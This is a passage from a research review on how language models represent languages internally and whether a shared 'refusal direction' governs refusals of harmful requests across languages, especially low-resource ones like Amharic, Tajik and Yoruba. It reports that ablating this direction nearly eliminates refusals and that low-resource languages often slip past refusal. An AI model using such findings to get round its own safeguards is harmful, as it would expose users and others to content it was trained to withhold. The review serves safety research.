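
In Gemma 3 4B, states from prompts that asked for English made the model switch to English at layers 15 and 16, and it made no measurable difference which sentence they came from. From layer 17, the right sentence worked better than the wrong one. The choice between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, came only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order:

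| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer repeated the test with reading questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language but not in another. Copying the state from the successful run into the failed run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from other questions left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The copied state may contain little more than the chosen letter, A, B, C or D, so the result is better evidence about timing than about shared meaning.

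Qian and Scherrer interpret the early step as an English default that the model later replaces with the target language. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the states that caused the switch came from prompts in which English was the requested language. The experiment shows when a request for English takes effect, but not that the model defaults to English.

The early signal may not be specific to English either. Qian and Scherrer group high-resource languages in Latin script with English, because they switch at about the same layers. In the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, Italian took over early. When the original target was Khmer, patches from prompts that asked for Chinese or Hindi took effect later and changed the language in only 44% and 42% of cases, respectively. The pattern could reflect a group of well-represented European languages that the model handles in similar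 ways.

Evidence from word order fits a shared space with English labels better than a hidden English translation. In *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), Llama 3 8B translates the German "den roten Apfel" (the red apple) into French, which puts the noun first ("pomme rouge"). When the model is about to write the noun, the logit lens shows the English word "apple" in the middle layers. If the model were composing an English sentence first, "red" would be the more natural next word.

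The same study found an English signal in the inner layers of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, but not in those of mGPT, which has balanced training data. In all three models, patching usually changed the word order first, then the language, then the concept. Qian and Scherrer report that the final choice of language comes after the content, but they measured this on pairs of closely related languages, which may require a finer decision. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall in which the concept came before the language.

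### Where sharing is incomplete

Some languages share the space more fully than others. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, ran 1,000 questions through Llama 3 8B in each of five languages and plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English in every layer. Japanese and Korean started far away and moved closer in the middle layers but didn't fully converge with the others. Other models showed the same trend.

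A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of a hidden state, so the remaining distance may not involve meaning. Another of their measures suggests the languages share much of the meaning. For each question, they checked whether its closest neighbours in English were translations of its closest neighbours in the other language. The overlap peaked in the middle layers for all four languages, including Japanese and Korean.

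Tezuka and Inoue also identified neurons that move each language towards the shared space. Turning off 1,000 of them, about 0.2% of the model's neurons, made the hidden states of translations much harder to distinguish from those of unrelated sentences. Turning off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. The neurons differed between languages. Of all the neurons on the Dutch and Italian lists, 75% were on both, compared with 39% for Japanese and Dutch. A model may therefore use partly different neurons to map each language into the shared space, and it could learn to do this better for some languages than for others.

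Their experiments can't show whether the space is English, because they assumed that it was. They defined its centre as the average of the English hidden states and those of the other language.

Most of the evidence comes from languages with plenty of text. Harrasse and colleagues trained on five major languages, and Dumas and colleagues tested languages such as Russian, Finnish and Korean. But Qian and Scherrer tested Kashmiri, and their results suggest that a model may hardly represent some languages as separate output languages. When Gemma translated English into Kashmiri, a language detector classified 91.8% of the outputs in one test set as Hindi. Almost any patch from a prompt with another target language could override Kashmiri. A model might therefore map a low-resource language into the shared space through a larger related language, or map it there only partly, but the experiments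 so far don't show which.

Even when languages share a representation, the model may not use it to decide what to write. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They used seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, and presented each as open-ended English examples, open-ended French or Spanish examples, and English multiple-choice questions. They ranked the heads by how strongly each one affected the answer, and separately by how consistently each one represented a relation across the three formats. In four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the top 20 heads in the two rankings overlapped by at most four.

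The difference also appeared in steering. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to give the English opposite of "salty", and the researchers added vectors from French examples of opposites. The vector from the heads that most affected the answers mainly raised the probability of French words. The vector from the heads with the most consistent representation raised the probability of "sweet" by 54 percentage points. Across all the tests, the consistent heads transferred better between languages but usually had smaller effects.

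Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models contain abstract concepts, but that their answers come mostly from other components, which mix the concept with its format. If the same is true of harmfulness, a model could represent a request as harmful in every language but refuse it in only some.

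## Does the same internal signal produce refusal in every language?

Much the same internal signal seems to produce refusals across languages in which a model already refuses most harmful requests. A direction computed from English prompts affects refusals in German, Chinese and Thai, and directions computed from prompts in those languages affect refusals in English. In languages where the model rarely refuses, the English direction still has some effect, but directions computed from prompts in those languages are unreliable.

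### What the direction measures

To compare languages, researchers compute a harmfulness direction for each one. This is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to length 1. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of prompts share, including most of what marks them as German or Thai, so two languages can have parallel directions even if their hidden states are far apart. The dot product of two directions is their cosine similarity. If the English direction is (1,0) and the German one is (0.96,0.28), the similarity is 0.96, so they are almost parallel. A direction of (0,1) would have a similarity of 0 to the English one.

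Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), working mainly in English, first showed the importance of this direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. By intervening on the direction, they confirmed that it helps cause refusals.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found multidimensional regions in which every direction affects refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or pointing out that a question is incomplete. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering the model along any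 of the directions made it refuse more often in nearly the same way, on both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. One direction may therefore be good enough for counting refusals.

It is less clear what the direction represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. A direction computed as a difference of averages can mix the two, and the mixture depends on which harmful prompts are used.

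### The case for a universal direction

Wang and colleagues used only harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse. For each language, they listed the tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" in English, "Ich" in German and 我 in Chinese. With p as the total probability of these tokens at the start of the answer, a prompt's refusal score is

score = log(p / (1 − p))

They dropped harmful prompts with a negative score (p below one half). They then drew 128 of the remaining harmful prompts per language, along with 128 harmless ones.

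The resulting directions were roughly parallel across languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity peaked around layer 12 of 32. Wang and colleagues then tested directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai on other languages, and each strongly affected refusals in all the languages where the models normally refuse. For example, adding the English direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most of the 14 languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. Thai is unrelated to English and has its own script, so shared words or spelling can't explain the result.

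The models also seemed to fail in a similar way across languages. The harmful prompts they answered had hidden states between those of harmless prompts and those of harmful prompts they refused. In six languages, including Japanese and Russian, Wang and colleagues shifted the hidden states of the answered prompts towards those of the refused ones. Compliance with these prompts fell from 100% to 25% or less.

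The exception was Yoruba, where adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%. Directions computed in Yoruba transferred poorly to other languages, though somewhat better in Gemma, which refused Yoruba requests more often than the other two models. Wang and colleagues therefore claim universality only for "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model consistently refuses harmful requests.

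A language can provide a useful direction even if the model's refusal in that language is far from perfect. Wang and colleagues flag compliance above 10% as a vulnerability. Qwen 2.5 7B exceeded that rate in German, Chinese and Thai, their three non-English source languages, but directions from these languages still worked.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, so it could have been a special case. Ivanova repeated the experiments in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen 2.5 14B. Adding the English direction reduced the compliance rate from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, but only from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik.

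Ivanova takes the Bashkir and Tajik results as evidence that the English direction has limited power in languages that the model represents poorly. That is true of the final compliance rate, which was still over 40% for harmful requests in both languages. But the rate had fallen by nearly 50 percentage points in each, about twice the drop in Belarusian, where compliance was much lower to begin with. Something in the model's later layers evidently responds to the English direction during Bashkir and Tajik prompts too.

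Adding the direction at greater strength might have worked better. Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and added it at increasing strengths. This restored refusals in many low-resource cases, but the full effect required more strength than in high-resource languages, and some harmful prompts still got an answer. Adding a direction is also a crude test, because Arditi and colleagues found that it can make a model refuse harmless requests too.

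Ivanova's other experiment compared directions from all four languages. The table shows how much intervening on each direction changed refusals, as a fraction of the largest possible change. A negative number means that refusals changed in the opposite way to what was intended.

| Direction computed in | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
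| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The Belarusian direction was nearly as effective as the English one in English and Belarusian. Directions computed in Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language tested, including their own. Ivanova concludes that these directions are too weak or noisy to control refusal.

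The Tajik direction may still have a real effect, because its scores of 0.63 in Belarusian and 0.30 in English are hard to explain as pure noise. It may contain part of the common signal and so work best in languages where the model normally uses that signal. The scores in the last two columns are less precise than they look, because they depend on the few requests that the model ordinarily refuses. In Tajik, the model refuses about 46 of 572 requests, so a change in five answers would move the score by about 0.1.

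The method may put these languages at a disadvantage. Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues' procedure, which keeps only harmful prompts that the model is inclined to refuse. There may be few such prompts in Tajik, which would make an average over them noisy.

The choice of layer could also matter. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it (a similarity of about −0.01). The Bashkir signal was most similar to the English direction at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. The model may therefore form a related signal in these languages at different layers, where it might not trigger a refusal in the usual way.

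Being related to a better-resourced language doesn't guarantee a working refusal signal. Belarusian is close to Russian, and both use Cyrillic script. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Farsi, a medium-resource language, but Tajik uses Cyrillic script and Farsi uses Arabic script. This difference may keep the model from processing Tajik as a form of Farsi, though no experiment here tests that.

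The transfer results for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all come from one model. Wang and colleagues tested several model families, and their results for Yoruba were different in Gemma than in Qwen or Llama. Another model might therefore give a usable direction in Tajik.

### How well harmful and harmless prompts separate

Even if two languages have parallel directions, harmful and harmless prompts may lie much closer together in one of them. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which describes how cleanly points fall into groups. For one prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its score is

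s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A harmful prompt that is on average 6 units from other harmful prompts and 8 units from harmless ones scores (8 − 6) / 8 = 0.25. If both distances are 8, it scores 0. A language's score is the average over all its prompts and can range from −1 to 1.

Ivanova's scores for Qwen 2.5 14B are in the top row of this table, with Wang and colleagues' scores for three smaller models below:

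| Model | English | German | Belarusian | Yoruba | Tajik | Bashkir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.356 | – | 0.169 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.218 | – | 0.317 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.389 | 0.241 | – | 0.288 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.306 | 0.288 | – | 0.230 | – | – |

In the 14-billion-parameter model, a score of 0.356 means roughly that an English prompt is 55% further from the other group than from its own. In Bashkir, the difference is only about 5%. Ranking the languages by score gives almost the same order as ranking them by refusal rate. This seems to support Wang and colleagues' explanation that models answer harmful requests in some languages because they don't separate those requests well enough from harmless ones.

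The smaller models fit this explanation less well. Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B have higher silhouette scores in Yoruba than in German, although they refuse far less often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group. The distances within such a group are small, which raises the score even if the two groups are close together. A model might also place Yoruba prompts close together because it doesn't detect many of the differences between them.

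The silhouette score also uses every dimension of the hidden state, including those that reflect a prompt's topic or length. Two groups can have a low score and still differ consistently along one direction. So the low scores in Bashkir and Tajik don't prove that the model has failed to detect the harm.

### Measures that find less in common

African languages provide further evidence against a direction common to all languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compares the English direction with those of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It measures how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts also appears in the other language. With r for the English difference before scaling (the harmful average minus the harmless one) and rₖ for the same difference in language k, the retained share is

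retained share = (r · rₖ) / (r · r)

If r is (4,0) and rₖ is (0.2,3), the share is 0.8 / 16, or 5%. The second language has a sizeable difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but that difference is nearly perpendicular to r.

At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, the share was between −8% and 9% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Swahili's share was slightly negative in the other two models, so whether a language shares the English signal depends on the model as well as the language.

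This study compared directions without intervening on them, so it can't show whether the English direction would affect refusals in Hausa. It also compared only one layer, so it could have missed a signal that appears in an earlier or later layer, which Ivanova's results suggest can happen. Tokenization may also be a problem, particularly in Amharic, because the models split its words into many fragments.

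Every PolyRefuse prompt in the other experiments is a translation from English. The prompts therefore have the same topics and similar phrasing in every language, which could make the directions look more alike than they would for requests that people naturally write. The African study partly addresses this weakness. Native speakers corrected machine translations, then rewrote them to fit local culture and usage. Within each language, the corrected and rewritten prompts gave nearly the same direction (a similarity of at least 0.95), and neither direction was much closer than the other to the English one. But the rewritten prompts also began as English ones, so they may not include harms specific to Ghana or Ethiopia.

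Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for more specific signals in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, they picked the five features at each layer that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one. They measured the overlap between two languages' lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists of five with two features in common score 2/8, or 0.25.

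In Qwen's late layers, the Arabic and Russian lists of harmful-answer features had an overlap of 0.515, meaning they shared three or four features out of five. English was the most isolated language, with a late-layer overlap with any other language of at most 0.125 in Qwen, 0.042 in Gemma and 0.033 in Llama.

These results can be consistent with the finding that the English direction works in so many languages, even though they seem to contradict it. A direction can combine hundreds of features, so two directions can be nearly parallel even if their top five features differ. The features also predict the model's answer, while the harmfulness direction comes from the difference between two kinds of prompt. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's prompts were often ethically ambiguous questions about technology, unlike the blunt requests in PolyRefuse.

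In some models, safety features are also hard to separate from language. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the five features most linked to harmful answers in Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful answers. But Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their output in Hindi, while Gemma mostly kept to it. Switching off a signal that was fully independent of language should not change the language of the output.

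### What "universal" can mean

The experiments mostly support a universal refusal signal in the sense that a model's later layers respond to the English direction whatever language the prompt is in, though the response is weaker in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. The results for low-resource languages contradict the stronger claim that harmful prompts in every language produce the signal by themselves, strongly enough to trigger a refusal.

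The claim about safety-aligned languages is in between, and it is partly circular. Wang and colleagues compute a direction from prompts that the model tends to refuse, then find that languages with many such prompts give good directions. Their result still shows that refusals in German and Thai rely on related directions, which wasn't guaranteed. But it can't explain why the model refuses in Thai and not in Tajik.

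The common direction may be a result of transfer and not its cause. Suppose safety training in English teaches a model to refuse when its hidden states move along a certain direction, and this carries over to the languages the model maps well into the shared space. Directions later computed in those languages will be parallel to the English one, because the same training produced all the refusals. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, training on English examples alone restored much of the refusal in 11 other European languages, which makes this explanation plausible.

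Alternatively, pretraining may already give the model a common representation of harm, which English safety training then connects to refusal. In that case, the common direction would help explain why transfer happens. One could test this by computing the directions before safety training, training the model to refuse in English only, and checking whether refusal increases most in the languages whose directions were initially most similar to the English one. Li and colleagues' work on toxicity comes closest to this test. They found that English training helped more in languages whose hidden states were more similar to those for English. But they measured similarity across translated sentences in general, so their result doesn't show that the model had a common direction for harm before it learned to refuse.

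## When refusal fails, has the model missed the harm or failed to act on it?

Both kinds of failure seem to occur. In small open models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages usually produce hidden states that differ from those of ordinary harmless prompts, but the difference is often too small to trigger a refusal. It is less clear whether the difference reflects harm or more superficial features, because in Swahili and Amharic it shrinks considerably when the harmless prompts also sound dangerous.

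### Why the answers can't settle the question

Suppose someone asks a model in Amharic for help with a fraud, and the model helps. It may not have recognised the request as harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, but the repair is different. A model that misses the harm has to learn to recognise it, while one that already recognises it may only need an adjustment to act on it.

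A model may also not understand the request at all. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. They also gave fewer harmful answers in those languages (52.7%, compared with 64.3% in English). Their refusal rate stayed near 25%, but the share of failed answers, such as unusable text, rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Larger models identified the goal of 60.1% to 94.7% of requests in the same languages, so poor comprehension is a less likely explanation for them.

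*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also reports that the better a model understood Yoruba, the more often it gave a helpful answer (a correlation of 0.81). In English the correlation was weak (0.20). The study concludes that whether a model engages with a Yoruba request depends more on comprehension than on safety policy.

Researchers therefore look for signs of recognition inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, shows that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A chat model's prompt ends with a few standard tokens after the user's request. Hidden states at the last token of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last standard token group by whether the model goes on to refuse. A harmful request that the model answers can therefore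 look harmful at the first position and acceptable a few tokens later. This result doesn't show how often that happens in Amharic.

### Harmful prompts still stand out

Aziz and colleagues tested whether models recognise harmful prompts, using a harmfulness direction computed from ten high-resource languages combined. They first checked that the direction affects refusal. Removing it from the middle layers cut refusals of harmful high-resource prompts to almost zero in Qwen 2.5 7B and below 15% in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they chose the layer where removal had the largest effect (15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and calculated the harmfulness score of every PolyRefuse test prompt at that layer.

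They summarised the results for each language with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose three harmful prompts score 5, 3 and 2, and two harmless ones score 2.5 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

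AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above chance even in the worst low-resource cases. Several model-language pairs had a high AUC but a low refusal rate. These results don't depend on a judge model, because the "harmful" and "harmless" labels come from the dataset, not from the model's answers.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score in the example fell by 10, the AUC would still be 0.83. Aziz and colleagues found that, in all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A harmful Khmer prompt could therefore score above most harmless Khmer prompts and still fall below the range in which the model usually refuses.

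Lower scores would also explain why the models needed more of the added direction before they refused in low-resource languages. A cut-off score chosen on high-resource prompts often sorted low-resource prompts badly, especially in Qwen and Llama. One or two examples of each kind from the target language were often enough to choose a better cut-off.

Restoring refusals by adding the direction is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model had recognised the harm. This kind of steering can cause refusals of harmless requests, so it could presumably also make the model refuse a harmful request that it hadn't recognised. The same caution applies to *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, which describes the refusal mechanism as present but inactive for requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, and uses the English direction to activate it. Success with this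 method would show that the later layers can still produce a refusal, but not that the earlier layers had detected the harm.

Aziz and colleagues present their results as a correction to Wang and colleagues, who attribute unsafe answers to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The two accounts may disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues measured separation at the layer where refusal begins, and they acknowledge that the model has to identify harm before that. Weak separation at that layer could mean that the model detected the harm earlier but passed on only a weak signal.

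### The failures that remain

Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of these failures. Their paper's title makes a stronger claim, calling them "action failures, not representation failures", but their analysis of the remaining failures shows why that claim is too strong.

They trained a classifier to flag harmful prompts from the hidden states, using high-resource prompts and 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. When the classifier flagged a prompt, they added the harmfulness direction. Every harmful prompt in the six low-resource languages then had one of four outcomes, in per cent:

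| Model | Flagged, refused | Flagged, not refused | Not flagged, refused | Not flagged, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.2 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 26.2 | 6.3 | 25.9 |

In Gemma, the classifier missed almost all the prompts that the model still didn't refuse with the direction added. In Qwen, it flagged about two thirds of such prompts, and in Llama about half. The balance between missing the harm and failing to act on it therefore seems to vary between models, although a model may have detected something in a prompt that this classifier missed.

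The most striking case is Amharic in Qwen, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, yet 52.1% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still got no refusal, even with the added direction. One possible reason is that Qwen can hardly write a refusal in Amharic. Garbled text counts as a non-refusal, so an attempted refusal that came out as nonsense would count as a failure. That would be a failure to act, which stronger harm detection wouldn't fix.

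### How little of the English signal remains

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, reaches a less optimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The team's dataset, LoDNA, contains literal and culturally adapted versions of prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline.

The retained share of the English signal was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these languages don't share a universal representation of harm with English.

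However, they suggest that the models represent the concepts without connecting them to refusal, rather than failing to understand the requests. This sounds much like the view of Aziz and colleagues. The disagreement is mainly about whether the signal of harm lies along the direction that produces refusals in high-resource languages.

The evidence that the models understand the requests is fairly weak. The paper says one Swahili answer from Mistral shows that the model clearly understood a harmful request, but the note beside the same example records only limited understanding. In another example, Qwen answered a Twi question in French, saying it seemed to be in Wolof, a language of Senegal.

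### What culturally adapted prompts add

Stilted translation is probably not the main reason for the weak signal. If the model missed the harm in literal translations only because of their unnatural phrasing, the adapted prompts should retain more of the English signal, and they generally don't. In Llama, the retained share for Swahili is 27.3% with literal prompts and 27.7% with adapted ones, and for Amharic it is −7.4% and −7.6%.

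The adaptations may be too small to provide a strong test. In one Swahili example, the two versions differ only in the word for "fake". Oppong and colleagues also subtract the same average for harmless prompts from both sets, which makes the resulting directions more alike.

They measured refusal as the probability that a model would begin its response with one of a list of standard refusal phrases. The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones, which again suggests that adaptation made little difference overall. These figures probably greatly underestimate how often the models refuse. The average for Swahili was about 0.2%, far below the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues found for Llama and Qwen. The different prompts may explain some of that gap, but models can also refuse in many ways that aren't on the list.

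IndoSafety is a stronger test of cultural differences. Its harmful prompts are in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and some cover risks specific to Indonesia, such as religious tensions and regional separatism. Aziz and colleagues' classifiers missed about 5% of all the harmful prompts and only 2.4% to 3.3% of the 1,316 about local sensitivities. But Qwen failed to refuse 39.4% of these local prompts, and Llama 49.8%, even after the classifier had flagged them and the method had added the direction. For all the harmful prompts, the figures were 27.9% and 37.8%.

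This suggests that local harms are less likely to trigger refusal but no harder to detect. But the harmless prompts in this test were ordinary instructions, so the classifier could have done well by flagging anything about religion or politics. A fairer test would include harmless questions about the same local topics.

### How both findings can be true

A model can have both a small retained share and a high AUC. For example, harmless prompts might average a harmfulness score of 0 in both English and another language, while harmful prompts average 10 in English and 1 in the other language. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5.

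The gap between harmful and harmless prompts is 10 in English and 1 in the other language, so the retained share is 10%. To find the AUC, pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random in the other language. The difference between their scores averages 1, and its spread is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(1 / 0.71) ≈ 0.92

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

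So the harmful prompt scores higher 92% of the time. Yet the model refuses practically nothing in the other language, because the threshold of 5 is eight standard deviations above the average harmful score. In English, where harmful prompts average 10, it refuses practically every one. With a threshold of 0.5 in the other language, the model would refuse about 84% of harmful prompts, but also about 16% of harmless ones.

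The two measures differ because the retained share compares a language's gap with the English gap, while AUC depends on how large the language's gap is relative to the spread of scores within that language.

### Where the findings conflict

This explanation works only if the retained share is positive. If it is negative, the average harmful prompt scores lower along the English direction than the average harmless one, and with the bell curves in the example, the AUC would be below 0.5.

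Both studies tested Amharic and Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Oppong and colleagues report a negative share in three of these four cases. The table shows it next to the refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues, both in per cent:

| Model and language | Retained share, literal prompts | Harmful refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 27.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Amharic | −7.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, Swahili | −1.1 | 22.9 |
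| Qwen, Amharic | −1.2 | 4.4 |

The case with the most retained signal also has the highest refusal rate, which fits the idea that the signal matters for refusal. But the negative shares are hard to reconcile with the AUCs well above 0.5 that Aziz and colleagues found in all four cases. Differences between models can't explain the conflict, because both teams used the same releases.

The choice of layer could explain part of the conflict. Oppong and colleagues report shares at layer 16 for every model, while Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 in Llama. Ivanova found with Bashkir and Tajik that a language's signal can match the English one at some layers and not at others. But the two teams' results also conflict in Qwen, where they used neighbouring layers, 16 and 15.

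The reference directions also differ. Oppong and colleagues used English alone, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which may average out features specific to English.

The most likely cause is the choice of harmless prompts. PolyRefuse uses translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their English harmless prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, their Amharic and Swahili ones from collections made for training assistants, and their Twi ones from parallel English and Twi text. Their harmful and harmless prompts therefore also differ in genre, length and topic, and these differences vary between languages.

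A small example shows how this can produce a negative share. Suppose the first number in a hidden state reflects harm and the second reflects the type of text. If harmful minus harmless is (1,3) in English and (1,−2) in Amharic, the retained share is

(1 × 1 + 3 × (−2)) / (1 × 1 + 3 × 3) = −5/10 = −50%

although harm contributes the same amount in both languages. Repeating the LoDNA measurements with translations of one set of harmless prompts would show whether this is what happened.

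Parallel prompts have the opposite weakness. If the harmful-minus-harmless difference is (1,3) in every language, most of the separation comes from the type of text. The AUC could then stay high even in a language where the model detected no harm.

### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this possibility in a direct reply to Aziz and colleagues. They trained classifiers on English hidden states only and applied them to translated prompts in nine languages. The easy test compared blunt harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The hard test used XSTest, an English collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and unsafe prompts with similar wording. These are the AUCs for Qwen 2.5 7B:

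| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results, with an AUC of 0.547 for Amharic in the hard test. The easy test reproduces the high AUCs of Aziz and colleagues with a classifier trained only on English, which suggests that pooling ten languages isn't the main reason their results differ from those for LoDNA. The hard test shows that a high AUC on easy prompts doesn't establish that the model recognises harm. The English-trained classifier was hardly better than chance in Amharic, but in Swahili and Telugu it still ranked the harmful prompt above the harmless one almost four times out of five, so much of the signal carried over from English.

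Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in languages with less text. The most obvious alternative explanation is poor translation of the prompts, so they translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored nearly the same for translation quality, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

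This check may miss the errors that matter most for XSTest, where many safe prompts depend on a word with two meanings. A translator might use the Telugu word for killing a person in the question about a computer process. That word could translate back to "kill", so the check would miss the error even though the Telugu question made little sense. Native speakers would have to check the translations to rule this out.

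The harmful prompts also change between the two tests, so the harder harmless prompts aren't the only cause of the drop in AUC. How many fragments the model splits each word into may also matter. Once Balani and Panda accounted for this and translation quality, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect, although nine languages are too few to separate these causes well.

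They also read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, after the standard tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states there are more closely tied to whether the model will refuse than to whether the request is harmful. The harmfulness signal in Amharic could therefore be stronger a few tokens earlier.

Similar problems arise even when no low-resource language is involved. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested classifiers on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. Their AUC fell from at least 0.996 on broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs. With their original thresholds, the classifiers still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Much of what looks like harm detection may therefore be detection of risky topics.

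Thresholds can also fail when only the set of prompts changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another test set. The low scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages may be part of a more general problem, that harmful prompts score lower when they differ from the prompts used to set the threshold.

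### Testing understanding directly

Knowing which requests a model had understood would remove some of this uncertainty. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) studies harmful requests rewritten in another script, and tests comprehension separately from the model's answer to the request. It concludes that the models can recover the meaning but fail to act on it. The suggested reason is that safety training generalises less widely than the abilities it is meant to restrain, so a model may be able to read text in a form its safety training never covered.

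This supports the view that models can fail to act on harm they could recognise. But a result from a familiar language in a different script may not hold for a language the model barely knows, and a model can recover a request's meaning without recognising it as harmful. A similar study in Amharic or Yoruba would need native speakers to write harmful prompts and similar-sounding harmless ones, and a check that the model understood each prompt. Researchers could then measure harmfulness scores and refusals only on those it understood. None of these studies takes all of these steps.

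## What narrows the gap between languages, and what does it cost?

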